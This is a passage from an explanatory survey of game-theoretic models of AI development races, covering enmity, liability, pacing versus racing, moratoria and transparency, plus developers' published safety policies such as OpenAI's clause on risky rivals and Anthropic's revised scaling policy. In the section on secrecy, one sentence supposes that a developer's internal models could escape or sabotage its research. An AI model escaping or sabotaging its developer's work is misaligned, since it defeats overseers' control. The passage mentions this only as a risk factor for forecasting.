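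Enmity can also fall if the prize changes. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), developers promise in advance that the winner will give away a share of any enormous profits. If the share is half, e starts at 1, and developers value a dollar given to good causes at 50 cents, then success is worth 0.75 to the winner and 0.25 to the loser, so enmity falls to two thirds. With two developers and public capabilities, this lowers the risk from 52 percent to 38 percent. It also raises the payoff each developer expects before knowing who is ahead, from 0.24 to 0.31.

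The weakness is that the winner might not keep its promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company that rich might be able to disrupt any legal proceedings against it.

Roussel and colleagues also extend the model by giving catastrophe a separate cost that can be larger than the value of winning. The original can represent this with a lower enmity, e. For example, if winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −3, enmity is 0.25. Their bigger change is to make safety a binary choice instead of a continuous one. A state either pauses, with no risk, or races, with a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. Mutual pausing and mutual racing can then both be equilibria. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when safety is continuous and capabilities are public, there is only one equilibrium for any given amount of luck in the race, so the second one probably comes from the binary choice. Weeks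 of testing are more like a continuous choice, but a decision to stop training is more like a binary one, and a forecaster who models it as continuous may miss an equilibrium.

### Luck, and losers who can still do harm

In the original model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose players are two states, add luck. A player whose score is higher by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−md)),

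where m is the *decisiveness* of the race. A score 0.2 higher wins 60 percent of the time if m = 2, and 88 percent of the time if m = 10.

In general the equilibrium has to be computed numerically, but if two developers are exactly level and know it, the solution is s = 2/(me), capped at 1. With e = 1, both take complete precautions when m = 2, and both choose s = 0.2 when m = 10. The original model is the extreme case in which m is infinite, so their safety is 0 and disaster is certain. Applying the original formula to a close race therefore assumes that the smallest lead decides the winner, and that assumption produces most of the risk.

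Luck also changes the effect of information. Developers who learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and feel less pressure to cut corners, or find that they are close and cut more. If small leads make little difference to who wins, the first effect matters more. In an example with µ = 1.44 and e = 0.9, public information is riskier than private information only when m is above about 6.

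Decisiveness may well rise over time. Early on, nobody knows which approach will work, so giving up safety for a little speed barely improves a developer's chance of winning. Once the route is clear, the same sacrifice can determine who wins. If so, a forecaster who relied on measurements of safety from the early years would overestimate it in later ones, even if no rival had entered or caught up.

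Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If two developers with e = 1 know nothing about capabilities, and the risk depends equally on the winner's safety and the loser's, each developer's safety falls from 0.75 to 0.375 and the risk rises from 25 percent to about 63 percent. Safety falls because half of the benefit of a developer's precautions now comes when its rival wins, and a developer with e = 1 places no value on that half. This version fits better if several developers are running dangerous models at once.

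A developer that is far behind can also add to the risk once luck or the loser's own AI can affect the outcome. In the original model with public capabilities, such a laggard can abandon every precaution without affecting the risk, because it never wins. *Safety Not Guaranteed* has a related result, which Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise as a wider gap reducing the risk when enmity is low but increasing it when enmity is high. The paper also finds that a laggard which is not very capable, or is only moderately hostile, holds back a risky technology until it has caught up. Forecasters should therefore consider how much the laggard minds losing before they assume that a long lead makes a race safe.

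### Many rounds instead of one decision

Developers choose precautions repeatedly and can see some of what their rivals did last time. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race of many rounds in which a developer is either safe or unsafe each round. An unsafe developer avoids the cost of precautions and moves v times as fast as a safe one, but if it is unsafe throughout, it has a probability p of a setback that wipes out its gains. Each round brings a small reward, and the first to finish wins a large prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which people play a race of this kind.

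When the prize is close and far larger than everything else, the payoffs per round are simple. They are the payoffs to the developer choosing the row, measured in units of what each developer gets when both are safe.

| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Developer unsafe** | 2v(1 − p) | v(1 − p) |

If only one developer is unsafe and it avoids a setback, it wins the whole prize instead of half, and wins it sooner. With v = 1.5 and p = 0.6, the payoffs in the bottom row are 1.2 and 0.6, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

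Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when p is above 1 − 1/v, which is 33 percent here. But developers in this model copy whoever is doing well rather than calculating an equilibrium, and unsafe conduct spreads unless it does worse than safe conduct against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Adding up the rows shows that this requires 3v(1 − p) to be less than 1, so p has to be above 1 − 1/(3v), or 78 percent. When p is between 33 and 78 percent, developers would be better off if they were all safe, but they gradually become unsafe.

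Han and colleagues also include developers that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. Adding them doesn't shift either threshold when the prize is close. When the prize is so distant that the reward in each round matters more, safe and copying developers take over in their main example, where p is 60 percent. A forecaster who moves the expected date of very powerful AI closer should therefore also reconsider developers' precautions, because those precautions may have depended on the prize being distant.

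When the chance of disaster is below 33 percent, the paper describes unsafe development as the better collective outcome and warns that regulation could do harm. But the model measures collective welfare by averaging the developers' payoffs. An extension spreads setbacks to other developers in the race, but still leaves out the public. A 30 percent chance of disaster might be worth accepting for two companies even if it would be terrible for everyone else.

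Developers also differ in how many others they compete with. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates the same race on networks. The results hardly change when every developer has the same number of rivals, but unsafe conduct becomes less common under almost all conditions when a few developers compete with a great many others. Frontier AI has a few very prominent developers, but there may be too few developers in total for a result about large networks to be of much use to forecasters.

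### Splitting the same resources among more developers

*Racing to the precipice* assumes that a new developer brings its own capability and takes nothing from the others, but in reality it may hire their researchers and buy chips that they would have bought. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) treats the number of developers and their total resources separately. Each developer divides its resources between speed and safety. In this model, when the same total is split among more developers, a larger share goes to speed, so very powerful AI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

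As an invented example, suppose that two developers split an industry's 100 units of computing power equally and each devotes 40 percent of its share to safety. The industry then uses 40 units for safety. If four developers split the same 100 units and each devotes 25 percent to safety, the industry uses only 25. A forecaster who tracks only the industry's total computing power would miss this drop.

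There is also a critical number of developers above which the expected value of reaching the goal, allowing for the danger, turns from positive to negative for a developer. Developers race even then because, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. A company's leaders may therefore sincerely believe that the whole race is a mistake and still race, so their public warnings are weak evidence that the company will slow down.

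Giving each developer more resources always brings the arrival date forward, but its effect on the danger depends on whether there are more or fewer developers than that critical number. Extra resources can leave more for safety when there are few developers, but they make catastrophe more likely when there are many. So a forecaster who predicts a boom in computing power can't estimate its effect on risk, or the fraction of resources spent on safety, without first estimating how many developers will share it.

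Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one developer can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down too. A press release would usually not be enough to make the commitment convincing.

### When safety pays

All of these models treat safety mainly as a burden on developers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses the common term "alignment tax" for the computing power and time that precautions take away from development. If safety also earns developers money or prevents financial losses, competition need not reduce safety.

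Many industries compete to be first without a collapse in standards. Askell and colleagues ask why drug companies, which gain a lot from reaching the market early, don't race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that these companies bear more of the cost of their failures. Customers avoid products they know to be unsafe or pay less for them, courts award damages, and regulators keep some products off the market. Together these pressures raise the minimum level of safety to one that most people will accept.

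Adding each of these incentives to the original model requires one change. The figures below are for developers with e = 1 and µ = 1.5 who know nothing about capabilities.

| | Risk with two developers | Risk with three developers |
|---|---|---|
| **No outside incentives** | 25% | 50% |
| **Liability** | 5% | 30% |
| **Minimum safety standard** | 25% | 40% |
| **Customers who pay for safety** | 0% | 0% |

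In the liability row, a developer that causes a disaster loses a further 0.25, a quarter of what success is worth. For a penalty of L, the equilibrium becomes s = µ/n + L/(1 + L). The second term doesn't contain n, so liability makes every race safer without changing how much safety falls when a new rival enters, and a forecaster who holds safety fixed is still wrong by 25 points.

The minimum standard requires s to be at least 0.6. It has no effect when there are two developers, because they already choose 0.75. When a third enters, the standard keeps s at 0.6 instead of letting it fall to 0.5. It also raises each developer's expected payoff from 0.17 to 0.2. Bueno de Mesquita similarly told UChicago Harris that companies may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to keep pace.

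In the last row, safer models attract customers, and the revenue makes up half of the speed lost to precautions, so the formula becomes s = 2µ/(en). When the third developer enters, s stays at 1, so a forecaster who holds it fixed is right. A fourth would lower it to 0.75. Rivalry can therefore have no effect on precautions over some range and a strong effect beyond it, and data from within that range won't show where it ends.

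Askell and colleagues expect these incentives to be weaker for AI than for drugs. Customers, and sometimes developers, can't easily tell how safe a complicated model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought the product. Liability stops adding to a company's incentive once the damages would take everything it owns. National regulators need to understand the technology to regulate it well, and companies can move abroad to avoid their rules.

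Customers also have less influence when the final prize is large, because the developer depends less on their money. In the repeated race, Cimpeanu and colleagues allow for customers who find out that a developer is unsafe and refuse its product for that round. With their values for the rewards and costs, v = 1.5 and p = 0.4, a developer in a very long race against a safe rival gets 1 per round by being safe and 1.44 by being unsafe. If customers catch it half the time, being unsafe gives only 0.72, so being safe is the better choice. In a race of 100 rounds for the same prize, being caught half the time only lowers the unsafe developer's payoff from 91.4 to 90.7, which is still more than the 51 it would get by being safe.

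How developers expect the competition to unfold may be the most important thing for a forecaster to settle before choosing a model. Reputation and revenue will support precautions, even with many rivals, if developers expect to sell products for decades, but these incentives will probably count for little if developers expect one decisive prize within a few years. Askell and colleagues regard the case for a definite finish line as speculative and think AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead, but the forecast depends on what the developers believe.

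Liability also has to be set at the right level. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) works out the conditions under which a single company would release a model at the right time for society. Suppose that a safe model earns the company $2 billion and gives its customers another $6 billion in benefits, while an unsafe one does $40 billion of harm. Ignoring the value of what people would learn from a release, society should accept one if the chance that the model is unsafe is below one in six. The company will use the same threshold if it is liable for $10 billion, because it then bears a quarter of the harm and receives a quarter of the total benefit. If it is liable for only $4 billion, it will release the model whenever that chance is below one in three.

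Even well-chosen liability doesn't remove the effect of rivalry. When the first company to release gains a lasting advantage, two companies may both release early although both would earn more by waiting. Choi and colleagues find that this becomes more likely when the two models are similar, because similar models tend to be safe or unsafe together. A company that expects its own model to be safe then also expects its rival's model to be safe and to compete for its customers, so it has more to gain from releasing first.

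A rival can also make a company wait. If their models are similar and private testing is unreliable, the easiest way for a company to learn whether its own model is safe is to watch the other's release. Both may then hold back, even when releasing immediately would earn them more in total. For a given first-mover advantage, Choi and colleagues find that companies release too early when they think the danger is low. As the perceived danger rises, they begin to wait for each other, and eventually neither would release first even if they were cooperating. A model that assumes a fixed testing period, or that a closer rival always means less testing, would miss this pattern.

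## Modelling how development speed responds to rivals

In *Racing to the precipice*, a developer can go faster only by taking fewer precautions. Real developers can also buy more chips or hire more researchers, and having a rival may lead them to spend more or less on these. Economists have studied that choice since the late 1970s using models of patent races, in which several companies pay for research and the first to make a discovery gets most or all of the reward.

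### More rivals and an earlier discovery

*Market structure and innovation* (Loury, 1979) models companies competing to make a discovery. Each company pays once, at the start, for a given chance per year of making it. With more rivals, each company buys less research because it is less likely to win, but the discovery still comes sooner because more companies are looking for it.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market structure and innovation*, changed one assumption, so that companies pay for research as they go and stop paying once anyone succeeds. Each company then does more research when a rival enters, because the new rival makes it less valuable to still be in the race next year and so increases the gain from winning now.

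Suppose the prize is worth 100, companies discount the future at 10 percent a year, and the cost of research rises with the square of its speed. Costs are set so that two companies each make the discovery at a rate of 0.5 a year. A third company then enters.

| | Each company's rate per year | Expected wait for the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| **Two companies** | 0.50 | 12 months |
| **Three, with speed held fixed** | 0.50 | 8.0 months |
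| **Three, paying at the start** | 0.46 | 8.6 months |
| **Three, paying as they go** | 0.58 | 6.9 months |

A forecaster who held each company's speed fixed would be wrong by about a month in either case, and the direction of the error would depend on whether the companies commit their spending in advance or pay as they go. AI developers do both. They commit to data centres years ahead, but they can cut spending on salaries and rented computing power fairly quickly if they lose.

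In *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980) found that competition can make research faster than is best for society, even when the discovery itself poses no danger.

### Close rivals and distant ones

In these models, a company's past research has no effect on its chance of success today, so a company that has worked for ten years has no lead over one that has just started. Studying the effects of a lead requires a model in which past research affects the chance of success.

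*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models how companies respond to rivals in a race to develop a technology. In the simplest case, a company's chance of success rises with the time it has spent on research, and two companies can't both make money if they both stay to the end. The company that starts first, even by a day, then faces no competition. Both companies can work out that the leader will be the first to reach the point where staying is profitable. The follower would have to quit then, so it quits now to save money. It does so even though its chance of winning may be almost as good as the leader's, because it can never become the more likely winner.

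A follower that could overtake the leader has a reason to stay in the race. In another of their examples, each company takes one step per period or pays more than twice as much to take two, and learns its rival's choice only after the period ends. Companies that are level take two steps unless the finish is too far away. A company two steps behind quits, while a company one step behind chooses at random between quitting and taking two steps. Suppose the prize is 100, one step costs 8, two steps cost 20, and the leader needs one more step. If both finish in the same period, the one that has done more research wins. In equilibrium the follower quits with probability 76 percent and otherwise takes two steps, hoping that the leader takes only one, which happens 40 percent of the time. As the periods get shorter, the follower loses its chance to surprise the leader and quits even when it is barely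 behind.

*Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) models a race with two equally difficult stages, in which companies can choose any speed. The figures below come from solving the model with a prize of 10, a discount rate of 10 percent a year, and a research cost of 1 + p² a year, where p is the rate at which a company completes its current stage.

| Position | Expected time for a company to finish its current stage |
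|---|---|
| **Level, both in the first stage** | 6.2 months |
| **Ahead** | 5.4 months |
| **Behind** | 8.8 months |
| **Level, both in the second stage** | 3.5 months |

The follower slows down because finishing the first stage would only bring it level with a strong rival. If it catches up, both companies speed up a lot, because the former leader now has more to lose, the former follower has more to win, and each reacts to the other's higher speed.

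The fixed part of the cost determines whether the follower stays in the race. If it is 3 a year instead of 1, a company that falls behind quits immediately. Without a rival, the leader then slows from 4.8 months a stage, its pace while the two were level, to 6.3. AI developers have large fixed costs because just staying near the frontier requires a very expensive training run, so quitting is a realistic choice for a developer that is far behind.

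Harris and Vickers found much the same pattern in longer races. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. In their earlier model, which leaves out luck, the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival (*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, 1985). A single-actor forecast would correctly predict the winner's speed in that case.

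Falling behind doesn't always discourage a company. In *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, Doraszelski (2003) models a company's chance of success as depending on both its current research and the knowledge it has built up. The leader can ease off because its past work still contributes to its chances, while the follower has less accumulated knowledge and eventually works harder than the leader. Competition also isn't always most intense when the two are level. Doraszelski cites the sequencing of the human genome as an example of a race that doesn't end when someone falls behind. Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in 1998 from well behind, the project brought its target date forward by two years, and Celera completed a draft first.

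It isn't clear which pattern fits AI. Doraszelski finds that the follower may work less than the leader early in the race if each addition to knowledge is worth more than the last. That could describe AI if better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. If ideas get harder to find, the leader has more reason to ease off and the follower may catch up. The evidence from people is also unclear. A laboratory test, also titled *Racing with uncertainty* like the Harris and Vickers paper whose model it tested, found that leaders invested more than followers only when the followers were a long way behind.

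All of these models except the first two make speed depend on who is ahead and by how much. A forecast therefore has to track the gap between developers month by month and recalculate their speeds as it changes. Counting developers isn't enough, because three developers within a month of each other will probably behave very differently from a leader whose two rivals are each two years behind.

### When the leader endangers everyone

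In a patent race, a company that is beaten loses only its investment. Fudenberg and Koh's model of two competing developers adds a danger that both share.

1. Each developer chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) at every moment. Its capability is the total progress it has made so far, so one unit is a year's progress at full speed.
2. A *safety threshold* rises at a steady rate g, which is less than 1. It stands for the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle.
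3. The hazard depends on how far the more capable developer is above the threshold. At or below the threshold the hazard is zero. Above it, the hazard is positive and may grow with the distance.
4. Until a disaster happens, a developer's profit grows by a proportion α for each unit of its own capability and shrinks by a proportion β for each unit of its rival's. Development itself costs nothing.
5. A disaster ends both developers' profits for good. Each developer maximises its expected profits, discounted at a rate r.

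The third step explains why a follower can't make the race safer by pausing. Suppose g is 0.5, the threshold is at 10, the leader is at 12 and the follower is at 11. If the follower stops for a year while the leader races, the leader reaches 13 and the threshold 10.5, so the distance between them grows from 2 to 2.5. It would have grown by the same amount if the follower had raced too, so the follower has given up a year's progress without reducing the risk. If the leader stops instead, the follower draws level at 12 and the distance shrinks to 1.5.

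If the developers are level and one pauses, the other becomes the leader and the distance grows as before. Even during a pause, the hazard from existing models stays above zero until the threshold catches up with them.

In the paper's pacing equilibrium, the leader slows down or stops while the follower goes at full speed until it catches up. Once they are level, both follow the threshold. A forecaster who sees the follower racing therefore can't conclude that pacing has failed, because the leader may be waiting for it to catch up.

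### Pacing against racing in numbers

In the simplest case, the hazard is a constant λ whenever the leader is above the threshold. In this example, r = 0.10, α − β = 0.06 and g = 0.5, and both developers start at the threshold.

If both pace, their profits grow at 0.5 × 0.06, or 3 percent a year, with no risk. Measured in years of current profit, each developer's expected total is

1 / (r − g(α − β)) = 1 / (0.10 − 0.03) = 14.3.

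If both race, profits grow at 6 percent a year, but the hazard acts like an extra discount:

1 / (r − (α − β) + λ) = 1 / (0.04 + λ).

Racing and pacing are worth the same when λ = (1 − g)(α − β), which is 3 percent a year. When λ is 5 percent, racing is worth 11.1 and carries a 39 percent chance of disaster within ten years. Both developers would then be better off pacing.

Below 3 percent, developers can't sustain pacing. A developer that races alone faces the same danger as if both were racing, because it sets the frontier itself. It gains at least as much as it would in a joint race, because its rival is no further ahead. Each developer can therefore guarantee itself the value of joint racing by racing, and below 3 percent that is worth more than pacing.

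Above 3 percent, pacing is an equilibrium, but racing may be one too. That depends on whether a developer slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens would gain by slowing down. The leader can stay at the threshold for a while before it resumes racing. Giving up one unit of capability this way takes 1/(1 − g) years, or two years here. If the hazard λ is 5 percent, this avoids a cumulative hazard of 0.10, but it also lowers the leader's profits by a proportion α from then on. The slowdown is worthwhile only if λ/(1 − g) is greater than α, which gives the second cutoff.

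| Hazard | Equilibrium | With α = 0.12 and β = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| **Below (1 − g)(α − β)** | Only racing | Below 3% a year |
| **Between the cutoffs** | Racing and pacing | 3% to 6% |
| **Above (1 − g)α** | Only pacing | Above 6% |

With these values, racing is still an equilibrium at 5 percent, although it gives each developer 11.1 instead of 14.3. But if α is 0.08 and β is 0.02, the upper cutoff is 4 percent, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. The difference α − β is 0.06 in both cases, so the values of joint pacing and joint racing are the same. A forecaster who compared only those values would miss that the first industry could get stuck in a race and the second wouldn't.

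Between the two cutoffs, developers' expectations determine whether they race or pace. On one side of this range they can only race, and on the other they can only pace. The range is (1 − g)β wide, where β measures how much business developers take from each other. It is therefore narrow when developers profit mostly from their own progress, and it widens as they take more business from each other.

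For AI, α may well be much higher than 0.12. In the AI Futures Project's fit, the leading developer's revenue grows tenfold with about a year's progress. Revenue can't grow that fast indefinitely, and Fudenberg and Koh assume that α − β is below the discount rate. But if α were 0.62 and β 0.56, racing would remain an equilibrium up to a hazard of 31 percent a year.

"Only pacing" means that racing from every possible position is no longer an equilibrium, because a developer with a lead would sometimes prefer to slow down. It doesn't imply that a race between equals will stop if only one developer slows down.

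### How long pacing remains possible

Suppose the two developers are level but have already gone past the threshold. To pace safely, they first have to pause until it catches up, and they forgo growth and face the hazard while they wait. With a hazard of 5 percent and the values above, pausing for a distance D is worth

6.67 + 7.62 × e^(−0.3D),

compared with 11.1 for racing. Pausing is better as long as D is below 1.8. Developers that start at the threshold and race get that far above it in 3.6 years, and from then on both prefer to keep racing. They might agree to pace in the second year of a race and refuse in the fifth, with the same hazard and the same attitudes. A forecaster therefore needs to track the distance above the threshold as well as the gap between developers.

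If α is 0.12, a leader that is exactly at the threshold waits for its rival only if its lead is less than about 6.7 years of full-speed progress. If the lead is longer, the rival takes so long to catch up that the leader prefers to race. This limit is unlikely to matter in practice, at least with these values.

A constant hazard is convenient but not very realistic, since models slightly above the threshold are probably less dangerous than models far above it. The paper therefore uses an *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it has under the actual, changing hazard. In the example, a hazard that starts at zero and rises by about 0.6 percentage points with every year of racing has an effective hazard of 5 percent. The same cutoffs then apply to the effective hazard. The developers' discount rate now matters too, because more patient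 developers give more weight to the higher hazards later in the race and are more inclined to pace.

Faster safety progress favours pacing. With α = 0.12 and β = 0.06, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 3 and 6 percent to 1.2 and 2.4 percent. Racing is then no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 5 percent. Developers who pace at the threshold also give up less growth.

In this model g is fixed, but in reality developers fund much of the safety research and, if the previous models are right, will fund less of it when rivals are close. If racing lowered g from 0.5 to 0.3, the cutoffs would rise to 4.2 and 8.4 percent, which would make it harder to return to pacing. A forecaster can combine the two approaches by letting the safety share respond to the gap and g respond to the safety share. Fudenberg and Koh's cutoffs would then be only a first approximation, because they depend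 on g staying constant.

### Why two countries might choose a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in each country's own interest, a more hopeful conclusion than that of most race models. In their model, each country chooses once between pausing and racing. Racing adds 0.15 to a country's effective capability, but if that country wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W, the winner's advantage, has the same role as enmity. Both countries lose C if the winner loses control. Higher technological uncertainty, σ, makes a lead in capability less decisive.

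For level countries, with s = 0.85 and B = (1 − s)/σ, a mutual pause is an equilibrium when C is at least

W(1 − e^(−B)) / (2(1 − s)) − 1,

and mutual racing stops being one when C passes

sW(e^B − 1) / (2(1 − s)) − 1.

| | Only racing | Racing and pausing | Only pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **W = 1, σ = 0.1** | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| **W = 1, σ = 0.2** | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
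| **W = 0.7, σ = 0.1** | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

When the rivals are level, the moratorium model has the same three regions as Fudenberg and Koh's, and self-interest doesn't guarantee restraint in either model. A gap between the countries changes these regions. If one country is ahead by 0.2 and W and σ are as in the first row, both race when C is below 1.4 and both pause when it is above 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Mutual racing and mutual pausing are never both equilibria at the same value of C, so lack of trust is no longer what prevents a joint pause.

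The models differ most in how large a loss they assign to a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's developers lose their future profits, which corresponds to C = 0 in the moratorium model. In that model, evenly matched countries with C = 0 would race in all three rows of the table. The case for a moratorium depends on governments treating a loss of control as much worse than coming second. Roussel and colleagues cite polls, expert statements and new AI safety institutes as evidence that the perceived loss from a disaster is rising, but this evidence doesn't establish whether a government puts C at 1 or at 10.

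Developers in the other model can pace without such a high cost because they choose more than once. They keep earning profits while they pace, can see what the rival is doing, and can speed up if the rival does.

The models also differ on what a country or developer achieves by pausing alone. In the moratorium model, as in *Racing to the precipice*, only the winner's precautions matter. A country that pauses while an equally advanced rival races still wins 18 percent of the time, and no disaster follows when it does, so its pause cuts the total risk from 15 percent to about 12 percent. If C is large enough, that reduction outweighs the country's reduced chance of winning, and it pauses even though its rival races.

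Suppose instead that one racing country is enough to create the full 15 percent risk, whoever wins. Mutual racing then remains an equilibrium however bad the disaster would be, as in Abraham and colleagues' game. A mutual pause becomes slightly easier to reach, because it is an equilibrium from C = 1.3 instead of 1.6, but each country would have to trust the other to pause or check that it had.

To choose between the models, a forecaster has to decide how a pause by one side would change the danger. If the main danger comes from whichever project finishes first, a pause by one country reduces it somewhat, even without an agreement. If it comes from the most capable model in existence at any time, only a pause by the leader can reduce it.

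### Why knowing more can raise or lower the risk

*Racing to the precipice* suggests that secrecy about capabilities can be safer. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, which looks like the opposite result.

In the 2013 model, developers learn about each other's position in the race, and the leader takes fewer precautions if the race is close. Each developer chooses only once, so developers cannot break promises or respond to a rival's choice in a later round.

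In Fudenberg and Koh's version with secrecy, developers learn about each other's conduct. They start level, and both know it. Each can speed up in secret, and its rival finds out only when the new capability is deployed, after a lag L. If a developer cheats this way, the rival responds by racing, but by then the cheater has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps. The threat of a race deters cheating only if the lag is short enough.

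How short depends heavily on α and β. The figures below are for a hazard of 5 percent, with α − β = 0.06 as before.

| α and β | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| **0.08 and 0.02** | No limit |
| **0.12 and 0.06** | 14 years |
| **0.62 and 0.56** | 11 months |

In the first two rows secrecy hardly matters, because no developer hides a model for 14 years. In the third, a lead of less than six months of progress is valuable enough to end pacing. Secrecy also matters when pacing is only slightly better than racing. With α = 0.12 and a hazard of 3.1 percent, the limit is just under six months. The result that hidden capabilities undermine pacing is correct, but a forecaster should estimate how much business a small lead would win before assuming the effect is large.

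This version also assumes that a model creates no risk until its developer deploys it. A developer whose internal models could escape or sabotage its research would face some of the danger during the lag. That would make secret racing less attractive to a developer that understood the danger, but a rival could also be exposed to a hazard it had no way of seeing.

The 1983 patent race model adds a third effect. In it, companies see each other's progress only after a delay, so a company slightly behind stays in the race for the chance to overtake the leader before the leader reacts. Without the delay, the follower quits and the leader slows to a cheaper pace. Transparency could therefore reduce the number of developers racing, which neither AI model allows for.

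Roussel and colleagues find that uncertainty makes a pause easier to sustain, but their σ represents another kind of uncertainty, about whether superintelligence is achievable and what it would take. In their model, both countries know exactly how far apart they are. Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about this gap would also help, in line with the 2013 model, but they leave that question for later work.

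A forecaster modelling a transparency policy should first decide whether the developers would be pacing or racing without it. If they are racing, publishing test scores may show two of them that they are closer than they thought, which may lead them to cut precautions. If they are pacing, regular reports on what each is training let them catch any developer that cheats before it gets far ahead.

Information about a developer's speed is hard to separate from information about its position, because anyone who knows where it started and how fast it has gone can work out where it is now. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could work inside each developer and reveal its progress before deployment. An evaluator that reported only whether a developer had kept to an agreed speed would probably preserve most of the benefit while revealing less about the developer's position.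 It couldn't create pacing if the danger were too low. In the example, when the hazard is below 3 percent a year, each developer prefers to race even if it can see everything its rival does.

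## Evidence from developers' policies and conduct

Race models require forecasters to estimate quantities that nobody publishes, such as a developer's enmity or the business it would lose to a faster rival. Developers do publish safety policies, some of which cover how they would respond to a rival's actions, and journalists report paused training runs and hurried releases. To infer a response rule from this evidence, forecasters have to work out which developer acted first, what the other did, how long it took, and what else could explain its behavior.

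### OpenAI's clause on risky rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards a model needs before release or, for the most dangerous models, during development. OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) that it may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

To use the clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that critics still objected to the clause.

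This clause makes OpenAI's requirements depend on the least careful frontier developer. Suppose each rival independently has a 10 percent chance of releasing such a system in a given year, and OpenAI would use the clause 40 percent of the time if any did. The chance that OpenAI relaxes its requirements that year is then about 11 percent with three rivals and about 19 percent with six.

It is harder to say how far OpenAI's safeguards would fall. If its usual safeguards are 10 on some scale and the rival's are 4, the clause allows anything in between. The condition about overall risk may not narrow that range much, because it is easiest to meet when the rival's model has already made the harm possible. Forecasters can check whether OpenAI has used the clause, since it promised to announce any adjustment. The clause is probably still in force. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework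 for new laws in California and the EU, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

A policy can also depend on rivals less openly. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework said that the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published the same month, included a test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Once a rival has released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model no longer uniquely enables the catastrophe, and Meta can relax the requirement without invoking a clause about competitors.

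### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and removed that commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. The old policy had committed Anthropic to certain safeguards whether or not other developers adopted them. The new one argues that if Anthropic paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It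 therefore rewrote the policy in response to what it expected rivals to do, so a forecaster would be mistaken to look for a particular rival's move just before February 2026 as the trigger.

Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition when it announced the new version. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act. Politics had also turned against regulation, and the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that the highest standard of security for model weights was not yet achievable and would probably need help from the national security community.

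Competition is probably necessary to explain why Anthropic dropped the commitment, though it is not sufficient. Without competitors, the company could have kept its promise and waited until the safeguards were ready.

The commitment lasted 29 months, during which Anthropic added the safeguards its policy called for, at what it describes as a reasonable cost. It then removed the commitment before reaching the levels at which keeping it might have become very burdensome. As of January 2026, Anthropic had always kept the commitment, but a forecaster could only have observed its conduct in years when keeping it was easy.

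### What replaced it

The newest version of the policy, from July 2026, has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. These commitments mostly concern *highly capable* models. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of progress. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is about twice its historical rate suggests that this threshold is close.

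| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| **It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will** | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| **It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for safety** | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
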